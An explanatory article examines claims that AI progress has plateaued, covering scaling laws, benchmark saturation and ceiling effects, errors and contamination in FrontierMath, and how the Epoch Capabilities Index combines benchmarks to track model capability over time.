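# Claims that AI has plateaued: testing them with benchmarks and judging them by their date

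## What does it mean to say that AI has plateaued?

The claim that artificial intelligence has plateaued means that the most capable AI models have stopped improving, or nearly stopped. Commentators, investors and researchers have said this repeatedly since 2023, often just after a new model disappointed them, and others have replied with charts of test scores that were still rising. Both sides can be right, because they may be talking about different things. For example, someone may find the newest chatbot no more useful than the last one even as AI sets a new record in mathematics. The word "plateau" covers at least five claims, and evidence that refutes one does not necessarily refute the others.

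### What could stop improving

The models in question are mostly language models, which read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of a word. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text and code, then apply further methods known together as post-training. Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats post-training in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) mostly as a way of harnessing an intelligence that pre-training creates. Post-training produces reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had its first convincing results with them in mid-2023, as Pachocki recounts in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and released the first one, o1, in late 2024.

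The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. Some people count only released models, while others include unreleased ones, and this choice can change how fast progress appears to be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside the developer Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. Anthropic had earlier reported that its models' scores were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the difference came from new models that Anthropic had not yet released. TheZvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace.

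A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a code editor or a browser. The software that runs an agent and supplies its tools is called a harness, and a score depends on both the model and the harness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two research systems that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Experts rejected both papers that one system wrote, while reviewers judged the other system's papers to be on a par with accepted conference papers. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks differed and the second system's builders ran their own evaluation, but it shows why a low score may reflect weak elicitation (too little effort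 spent on getting a model's best performance) as well as a weak model.

### Five claims that share a word

The simplest version of the claim is that the best score has stopped rising. Testing it requires a record of the highest score that any frontier model has reached by each date, on one version of a benchmark and with comparable harnesses. The benchmark must also be hard enough that models could still score higher. A single new high score refutes the claim if it beats the old one by more than the measurement error. But the highest score stays flat between model launches, so a few months without a rise are weak evidence of a plateau.

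A more careful version of the claim is that the score is still rising, but more slowly than before. New records do not refute this. Testing it requires comparing how fast the score rose in an earlier and a later period, and the claim is false if the later rise is at least as fast.

Other people mean that larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains. Here the quantity to measure is the improvement that each multiplication of computing power buys, with the data and the training method as constant as possible. The usual yardstick is the loss, also called log-perplexity: the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Researchers commonly describe the loss by a scaling law of the form

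L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is the computing power spent on training, E is a floor that no model can get below, and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would leave about 89% of the distance to the floor. The next tenfold increase would again remove 11% of what remained, which is a smaller amount at ten times the price. In that weak sense returns have always shrunk, and the claim is true but not news. It has content if it says that new runs land above the curve that earlier runs predicted, or that the same fall in loss no longer buys the same new abilities. A larger run that lands on the curve refutes the first version. The floor complicates matters, since nobody knows where it lies for real data, as kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ* notes among the limits of the measure.

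Some people mean that a new model fell short of expectations. Calcalist's *AI plateau?* (2025) made this claim about GPT-5 in the week after its launch. It reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something like an expert with a doctorate, but users found that the model miscounted the letters in "blueberry". Testing such a claim requires an expectation written down before the launch, preferably as a number, and a result to compare with it. The claim is false if the model reached that number, but a shortfall may mean that the forecast was too optimistic.

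The last claim is that new models make little difference to most users. Testing it would mean comparing what people get done in their actual work before and after they switch models, and a clear jump in output or quality would refute it. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) makes this claim, arguing that most firms are nowhere near exhausting the capabilities they already have. It cites survey findings that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while the use of agents stayed in single digits in almost every function. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August of that year. These adoption figures make the claim plausible but don't test it, because none of them compares the same users on an older and a newer model.

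### One true, another false

The article in The National assumes that capabilities are accelerating and calls for a slowdown partly for that reason, so its claim about users is consistent with the best scores still rising. We also have reason to expect benefits to users to arrive in jumps. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that two models from the previous November, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, were only incremental improvements but had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which they could solve much harder coding problems. If he is right, users may notice no improvement from several models in a row and then a large one from the next, even while benchmark scores climb steadily. This is one developer's impression, but the mechanism is easy to believe, because an agent that fails at the last step of a job is of little use until it can complete that step.

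OpenAI's pre-training figures, which Pachocki published in November 2026, offer a cleaner case. Log-perplexity on the company's main evaluation set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi (2026) reads the curve as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5. If he is right, OpenAI's pre-training plateaued for more than two years while the company's models kept improving at most of what people test.

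Even so, the curve does not show that larger training runs had stopped producing better models. It orders models by release without accounting for how much computing power went into each, so a flat stretch may only mean that OpenAI spent its money on other things. The curve's shape is also uncertain, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the held-out data is small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, which TheZvi thinks is unlikely but possible.

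Plotting scores against computing power does not settle the question either, because the result depends on the benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) plotted frontier models this way and found a clear pattern of gains on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but no such pattern on two tests of competition mathematics. Reasoning training strongly improves mathematics scores, which may be why computing power alone predicted so little there.

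### A working definition

A claim that can fail needs numbers. Let F(t) be the best score on a measure M that any frontier model has reached by date t, and let the average slope between two dates be

s(a, b) = [F(b) − F(a)] / (b − a)

Then there is a plateau on M from t0 to t1, relative to a baseline that begins at an earlier date tB, if

s(t0, t1) < k · s(tB, t0)

where k is a fraction stated in advance, say a quarter. With k close to zero the definition captures the claim that scores have stopped; with k just under one it captures any slowdown at all. The speaker has to name the measure and its scale, the two windows, the fraction, and whether unreleased models count.

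Each of these can reverse the verdict. For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and o1 91.8%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). METR's time horizon, by contrast, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, written shortly after GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, gives METR's estimates at the time, for 50% success, as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The slopes below are calculated from these figures and the release dates.

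| Measure and scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (34 months) | Later interval | Later slope ÷ earlier slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percentage points | 43.9 to 86.4 | 86.4 to 91.8 (o1, 21 months) | 0.21 |
| MMLU, natural log of the odds | −0.25 to 1.85 | 1.85 to 2.42 (o1, 21 months) | 0.44 |
| Time horizon, doublings | 5.1 doublings | 4.8 doublings (GPT-5, 29 months) | 1.1 |
| Time horizon, minutes | 4.85 minutes gained | 132 minutes gained (GPT-5, 29 months) | 32 |

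With k at a quarter, only the first row, MMLU in percentage points, shows a plateau. With k at a half, the second row does too. Each slope is based on only two points, so none of these ratios is a very reliable estimate, but the spread between them is far too large to be noise.

The choice of baseline affects whether progress looks like a plateau as much as the choice of scale does. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, had a horizon of 36 seconds. Someone who started with it and moved to GPT-4 in March 2023 saw the horizon double about three times in three and a half months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled at less than a fifth of that rate, so the third row of the table counts as a plateau against this baseline. Many early users had this experience, which probably explains much of the disappointment in 2025.

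Claims of acceleration are open to the same objection. METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in an earlier period, but Infobae reports that METR thinks the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 under other choices of analysis.

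Even within one measure, there is a choice of success rate. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, prefers horizons at 80% success to the more popular 50%, because real work involves sequences of tasks. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will complete three in a row about 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a model that succeeds at each task 50% of the time. A model could improve a lot by one standard while barely improving by the other.

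### What an equal step means

A percentage score measures the share of a fixed set of tasks solved, so it must flatten near the top. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), have no upper limit. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* fits a line to the logarithm of the odds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and finds that the odds grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that constant rate, a model series that starts at 10% would reach 39% after one year, then 79%, 96% and 99%. The last yearly gain is under a quarter of the one before it. By the working definition, the series has plateaued in percentage points, although its odds are still growing at the same rate.

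On a logarithmic scale, equal steps represent equal ratios. A straight line on METR's chart therefore means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor each year, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. "Steady progress" on such a chart and "exponential progress" in hours describe the same data.

An index is harder to interpret because its makers choose the unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has no natural zero and no ceiling. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. Suppose the index rises 15 points a year, which would mean the horizon doubles every four months. If the index's slope fell to a quarter of that, it would be at the threshold of a plateau, but the horizon would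 still double every sixteen months. The horizon would still be growing exponentially, though much more slowly, so this slowdown would not support the separate claim that growth "is no longer exponential."

### Why expect a plateau

Any process that depends on a finite resource must eventually slow, so the bare prediction that AI will plateau one day is close to certain but not very informative. The more informative arguments are about a specific resource running out.

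AI progress could plateau because training runs out of text. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who expect progress to continue, cite a projection that training will use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Progress could also plateau because scaling becomes too expensive. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits progress into two technologies, the base model that pre-training produces and the reasoning added on top. On this view, base models improved exponentially until the cost of scaling became prohibitive around 2023. Reasoning then sustained overall progress, but it too should level off in the near future. The paper therefore treats the apparent exponential as a series of separate advances that ends when breakthroughs stop. The OpenAI figures fit the first half of this account rather well but the second half badly, because pre-training, which was supposedly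 exhausted, began to improve again in 2026.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, even when AI does the research, and that adding parallel agents increases speed more than the ability to solve harder problems. He also says that the experimental data are more limited than he would like.

An older and more radical objection concerns architecture. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that language models fail on problems unlike their training data, and that more scale will not fix this. Calcalist quotes him on the attempts to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5: "That failing is principled." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a milder version, a scenario for 2030 in which developers struggle with continual learning and creativity, reasoning generalises less well than they hoped,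 and investors see lower returns. Progress continues in that scenario, but more slowly, and the report does not claim that it is the most likely one.

### Why doubt one

The most common reply to claims of a plateau is that earlier predictions of one have failed. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that people were already announcing diminishing returns in deep learning in 2022, and that later measurements have so far exceeded each predicted plateau. They add that a limit measured on one model applies only to that model on that date, whereas a single demonstration permanently establishes a capability. This rule is sound for single tasks. The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because we would also expect to see a long series of failures shortly before a correct prediction. Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves say they cannot rule out a plateau.

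METR's visit to Anthropic provides a more direct argument, because its staff looked for inputs that might run out. In the passages that TheZvi quotes, they report no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but they also say that their understanding changed several times and that they are not confident in the assessment. Outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

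How long the recent speed-up lasts depends partly on its cause. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses about 80% of it now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If so, better models help produce better models, and the speed-up partly sustains itself. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. In that case, it would last about as long as investors are willing to keep funding that growth.

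## When does a flat benchmark score mean that progress has stopped?

A flat score is evidence of a plateau only if the benchmark could still have shown an improvement, and many benchmarks can't show one. Near the top of the scale, too few unsolved questions remain to show which of two good models is better, and near the bottom, a model can improve steadily and still solve nothing.

### How steady progress turns into a flat line

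The usual way to relate ability to a test score is the logistic curve. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty d, both in units called logits, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Suppose that all the questions on a test are equally hard, and that the best models' ability starts equal to that difficulty and rises by one logit every six months. The third column of the table gives their scores. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a test on which 10% of the questions are faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong, and no model can earn those points.

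| Months | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Score with 10% faulty | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – | 45% | – |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 66% | 21 |
| 12 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 79% | 13 |
| 18 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 86% | 6 |
| 24 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 88% | 3 |

On the sound test, the six-month gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, even though ability rises at a constant rate. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so their scores level off more gradually.

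The faulty test is more misleading. Its ceiling is 90%, so at 88% the models have less than two points left to gain, while an analyst who doesn't know about the faults would think they have twelve. Converting scores to the logarithm of the odds, the usual remedy for a ceiling, doesn't help here, because it gives half-yearly gains of 0.85, 0.69, 0.45 and 0.24 logits when each was really 1. Dividing every score by 0.9 before the conversion gives the correct gains, but the analyst has to know the error rate to do that.

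Flawed tasks don't always lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark. The best models scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, even though OpenAI judged roughly 30% of its tasks flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This is possible because some of the flawed tests accept incomplete solutions.

### How common saturation is

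*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation, most of which developers cite in model releases or researchers cite often. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if chance could explain the differences between the best models' scores and those scores are close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because the scores may be bunched far below the ceiling. The definition does not consider human performance, since models that have surpassed it can still differ from one another.

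To measure this, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ on a leaderboard, estimate the standard error of the gap between them, and compute

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

and n is the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. They found an index of 0.7 or more, which they call high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 0.9 or more on 14 of those.

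The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated, because it depends more on a choice made in the formula. The formula uses √n where the textbook standard error has n, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.84, but it would be 0.03 with n in place of √n. When Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters across their sample, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

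They also recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks and examined which were associated with saturation. When they analysed the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation index is calculated using the number of questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

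Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference, including private questions, open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, and questions not generated from templates. The evidence on private questions is weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. The number of citations no longer mattered once the analysis accounted for age.

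Similar scores among the best models on a well-known benchmark are weak evidence about whether AI is improving, because the same models may be far apart on another test. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the five best coding models scored within 1.3 points of each other on a coding benchmark but were 9.1 points apart on difficult science questions. This is one comparison from a single-author preprint, but we would expect it if the models were already near the highest achievable score on the coding benchmark.

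### When the test is too hard

The logistic curve is as flat at the bottom as at the top. A model whose ability is five logits below the difficulty of the questions solves 0.7% of them, a model four logits below solves 1.8%, and a model three logits below solves 4.7%. On a test of 48 questions, there is about a 30% chance that the first two models both score zero, even though the second has 2.7 times the odds of solving any given question.

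This floor effect can persuade people that AI is making no progress on hard problems when it is getting steadily closer to solving them. Once the models reach the steep middle of the curve, the score rises quickly, and the same steady progress looks like a sudden acceleration.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from the bottom of the scale to the top in fourteen months. Epoch AI released the benchmark in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. Two of the problems are public, and the other 48 are reserved for testing. A model may reason at length and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, which a computer can check.

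Scores began near 5%. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best result that July was 6.3%, or three problems, by OpenAI's o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 solved none. Those zeros don't show which of the three was best, and each is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

In October GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%), one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* called that lead not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026, solving four problems that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%, or eighteen problems. If we treat each run as an independent sample, chance could explain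 any one of these steps, but not the whole rise from three problems to eighteen.

The test conditions changed over time. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were hitting it. It re-ran only some recent, strong models under the new limit. In January it found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem and that another problem was misstated. Connection errors also lowered some models' scores, including Grok 4's 2% in July 2025, which came from a run where they affected eight of the 48 problems.

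In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole FrontierMath collection, which includes three tiers easier than Tier 4. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

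That makes 19 faulty problems out of the original 50. If none of them could earn a point, the highest possible score on the old test was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was already about three-fifths of that. The real maximum may have been somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes guess what a misstated problem was meant to ask. But nobody could have known from the scores published in early 2026 that the top third of the scale was probably out of reach.

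The errors may also have distorted a judgment about limits. In October 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch concluded that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Those models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch later found faults in 42% of the problems, which leaves 58% sound. The match between 57% and 58% is probably partly luck, because we don't know whether the solved problems were the sound ones. Still, it suggests that many of the problems that seemed out of reach were faulty rather than too difficult.

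Correcting FrontierMath made progress look faster than it was. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a commercial blog, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. If those figures are right, the model's score doubled although the model had not changed. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% in June with the score of under 10% that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, got at the start of the year. Only Fable 5's score comes from the corrected set, so the comparison overstates the improvement, although the correction can hardly account for all of it. A review that relies on AI may also catch more of the errors that lowered models' scores than of those that raised them, and Epoch's human review may not have removed that bias entirely.

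On the corrected set alone, the record still rose from roughly 75% for GPT-5.5 to 88% for Fable 5, and then to 98% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two of the 43 problems are public, so 98% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. On 12 September, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had now solved every problem in the tier at least once and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The record must therefore stay flat from here on, whether or not AI keeps improving.

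Epoch already had a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. When we apply the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues to these five scores, we get about 0.78, which is in the "high" band even though models have barely begun to solve the test. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. It measures how tightly the top models' scores cluster, not whether those scores are near the maximum or near zero.

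### Scores that rise without the ability

Everything so far makes progress look smaller than it is, apart from the jump that came with the correction. Contamination does the reverse. It happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall what it should have to work out. If a model has memorised a fraction m of the answers and would solve a fraction p of the rest, its score is

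m + (1 − m) · p

If a model solves 50% of the questions it hasn't memorised, memorising a fifth of the answers raises its score to 60%. Contamination ranges from seeing the exact question with its answer to seeing a close variant or a discussion of the method, so Adamczewski and Bloom treat it as a spectrum. Open problems offer strong protection against contamination because there is no answer to memorise, at least until someone publishes a solution.

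OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which raises the suspicion of contamination. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked for this by comparing results on problems that OpenAI had with results on problems that Epoch had withheld. In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not, the opposite of what contamination would produce. In the easier tiers, where OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results make heavy memorisation unlikely in Tier 4, but the groups are too small to exclude a modest effect. The comparison also predates the correction, so faulty problems may have been unevenly spread between the groups.

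A score can also rise because developers train a model for a test's format, without using any of its questions. They may generate thousands of similar problems with the same kind of answer and the same grading rule, and the model may then improve much more on that benchmark than on other tasks requiring the same skill. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, since the format is usually public. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target explains why older benchmarks are more saturated and why private ones are no less saturated than public ones, but they say their data cannot establish the cause.

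Whether an error favours the claim that AI has plateaued depends on whether the error changes during the period in question. A ceiling, an unnoticed set of faulty questions or a test that is far too hard favours the claim, because each can hide real gains. Constant contamination does too: if models have memorised a fifth of the answers all along, a rise from 50% to 73% on the other questions raises the overall score only from 60% to 78%. New contamination and new training for the format favour the opposite claim, that progress has continued. So does correcting faulty questions or raising the token limit partway through, because only later models benefit.

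### What to check before calling a flat line a plateau

A flat score is far better evidence that progress has stopped when it is near the middle of the scale than when it is near either end, where the same gain in ability changes the score less. On the logistic curve, a small gain in ability raises a score of p at a rate of p(1 − p) per logit, which is 25 points per logit at 50%, 16 at 20% or 80%, and less than five at 5% or 95%. The number of questions matters too, because on 48 questions a score of 50% has a standard error of seven points, enough to hide several months of improvement.

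A benchmark's ceiling depends on the share of its questions that are faulty, so the next step is to look for an audit of the questions. If there is none, one can recalculate the slope for several plausible ceilings, say 100%, 90% and 70%. A slowdown that appears only with a ceiling of 100% may come from faulty questions. It also helps to check which questions remain unsolved. If all the best models fail on the same few, someone has to read those questions to find out whether they are the hardest ones or broken.

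If progress has stopped, scores on harder tests of the same skill should also be flat, provided they are not stuck near zero. By September 2026, scores of 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems were too close to the ends of the scale to show a modest change in mathematical ability. A test of intermediate difficulty would be more useful. Scientific American reported that in June the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research problems graded by paid experts. That score leaves room to rise or fall, but ten problems are too few to measure anything except a large change.

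Finally, the test conditions must have stayed the same, including the prompt, the token limit, the harness and the company hosting the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by Epoch in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. Another model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on the same questions through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. Differences that large can hide a year of progress if the newer model is tested under worse conditions, or create the appearance of a year's progress where there was none if it is tested under better ones.

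## What do indices that combine many benchmarks show?

An index that combines many benchmarks can cover a longer period than any single test, and makes it harder to support a claim by picking a favorable test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it set no record on GPQA Diamond or on SimpleBench, a test of common sense, according to scores that Epoch AI collected. But it raised the record from 19% to 25% on FrontierMath's easier tiers, and from 58% to 66% on a test of intuitive physics. Someone could have cited the first two tests as evidence of a plateau and the other two as evidence against one. An index combines such results into one score, although people still have to choose how to calculate it.

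### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They start from the logistic curve, but apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with ability around that point. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

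The equation can place two models on one scale only if test results connect them. For example, an old model that took an easy test and a new model that took a hard test are connected if a model released between them took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | – | 50% | 4 |

We can give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The old model scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. The middle model scores 88%, so its ability is 2, because 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) is 0.88. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, the middle model's score of 12% puts its ability two units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. We can therefore place the new model 4 units above the old one, although they never took the same test. Without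 the middle model, we could not tell from their two scores of 50% which is better.

One shared model is not enough, because we had to assume the hard test's slope. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put the new model at 3 and halve its lead over the middle model. A second model that took both tests would let us estimate the slope, unless it scored close to zero on one of them. The old model would be a poor choice because it would score 1.8% on the hard test if the slope were 1 and 0.2% if the slope were 2, a difference too small for a 50-question test to measure reliably.

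Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models do little to connect the benchmarks. A program then adjusted every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so they did not assume the steady rise in ability that they found.

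The method makes the strong assumption that a single number can describe a model. Its predictions still explain about 80% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A company's position on the index therefore depends partly on how many coding tests the index includes.

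### How well the method detects a change of pace

Ho and colleagues tested whether the method could detect an acceleration by using artificial data in which they knew when one began. They fitted two straight lines that met at a date chosen by the fit, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by a set ratio. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, they detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

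This speed comes with many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by at most 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a one-in-five chance to about two in five. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence can confirm. Their simulations concern accelerations, but a slowdown that shows up in a few months of index values deserves at least as much suspicion.

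The best fit to the real data had a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just under the factor of two set as the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls the 2024 acceleration consistent with one in METR's time horizon, though METR's came six months later and was less than half as large (40% compared with 90%).

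Agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence of a real acceleration if both share the same flaw. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that both accelerations may be a measurement artefact, because benchmarks and models are not independent of each other. Developers train models partly for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and researchers build new benchmarks around tasks that current models can almost do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks at four measures, including a combined mathematics index, but more measures help only to the extent that they don't share this problem.

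### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data and publishes the result as the ECI, with different units. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units in the paper and about 24 points on the index, so one unit is worth about 23 points. These are some of the leading models since GPT-4:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
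| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The values come from several editions of Epoch's data, which can differ by a few tenths of a point for the same model. The record rose by about 8 points a year before the break in April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose 17 points in thirteen months, or about 16 a year. With k at a quarter, this last stretch would count as a plateau only if the rise were below 4 points a year when compared with the period after the break, or below about 2.5 when compared with the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch's 90% intervals for the models from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro are roughly three to seven points wide. If GPT-5's value were three points too low and GPT-6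 Astra's three points too high, the true rise would still be about 10 points a year.

Over shorter periods, the index can appear to plateau even when progress hasn't slowed. It rose six points in the three months between o1-mini and o1, then only two in the next three and a half months, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing those periods would suggest that progress had slowed by 70%, but the uncertainty intervals for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, and the next record came two weeks later. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian statistical model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

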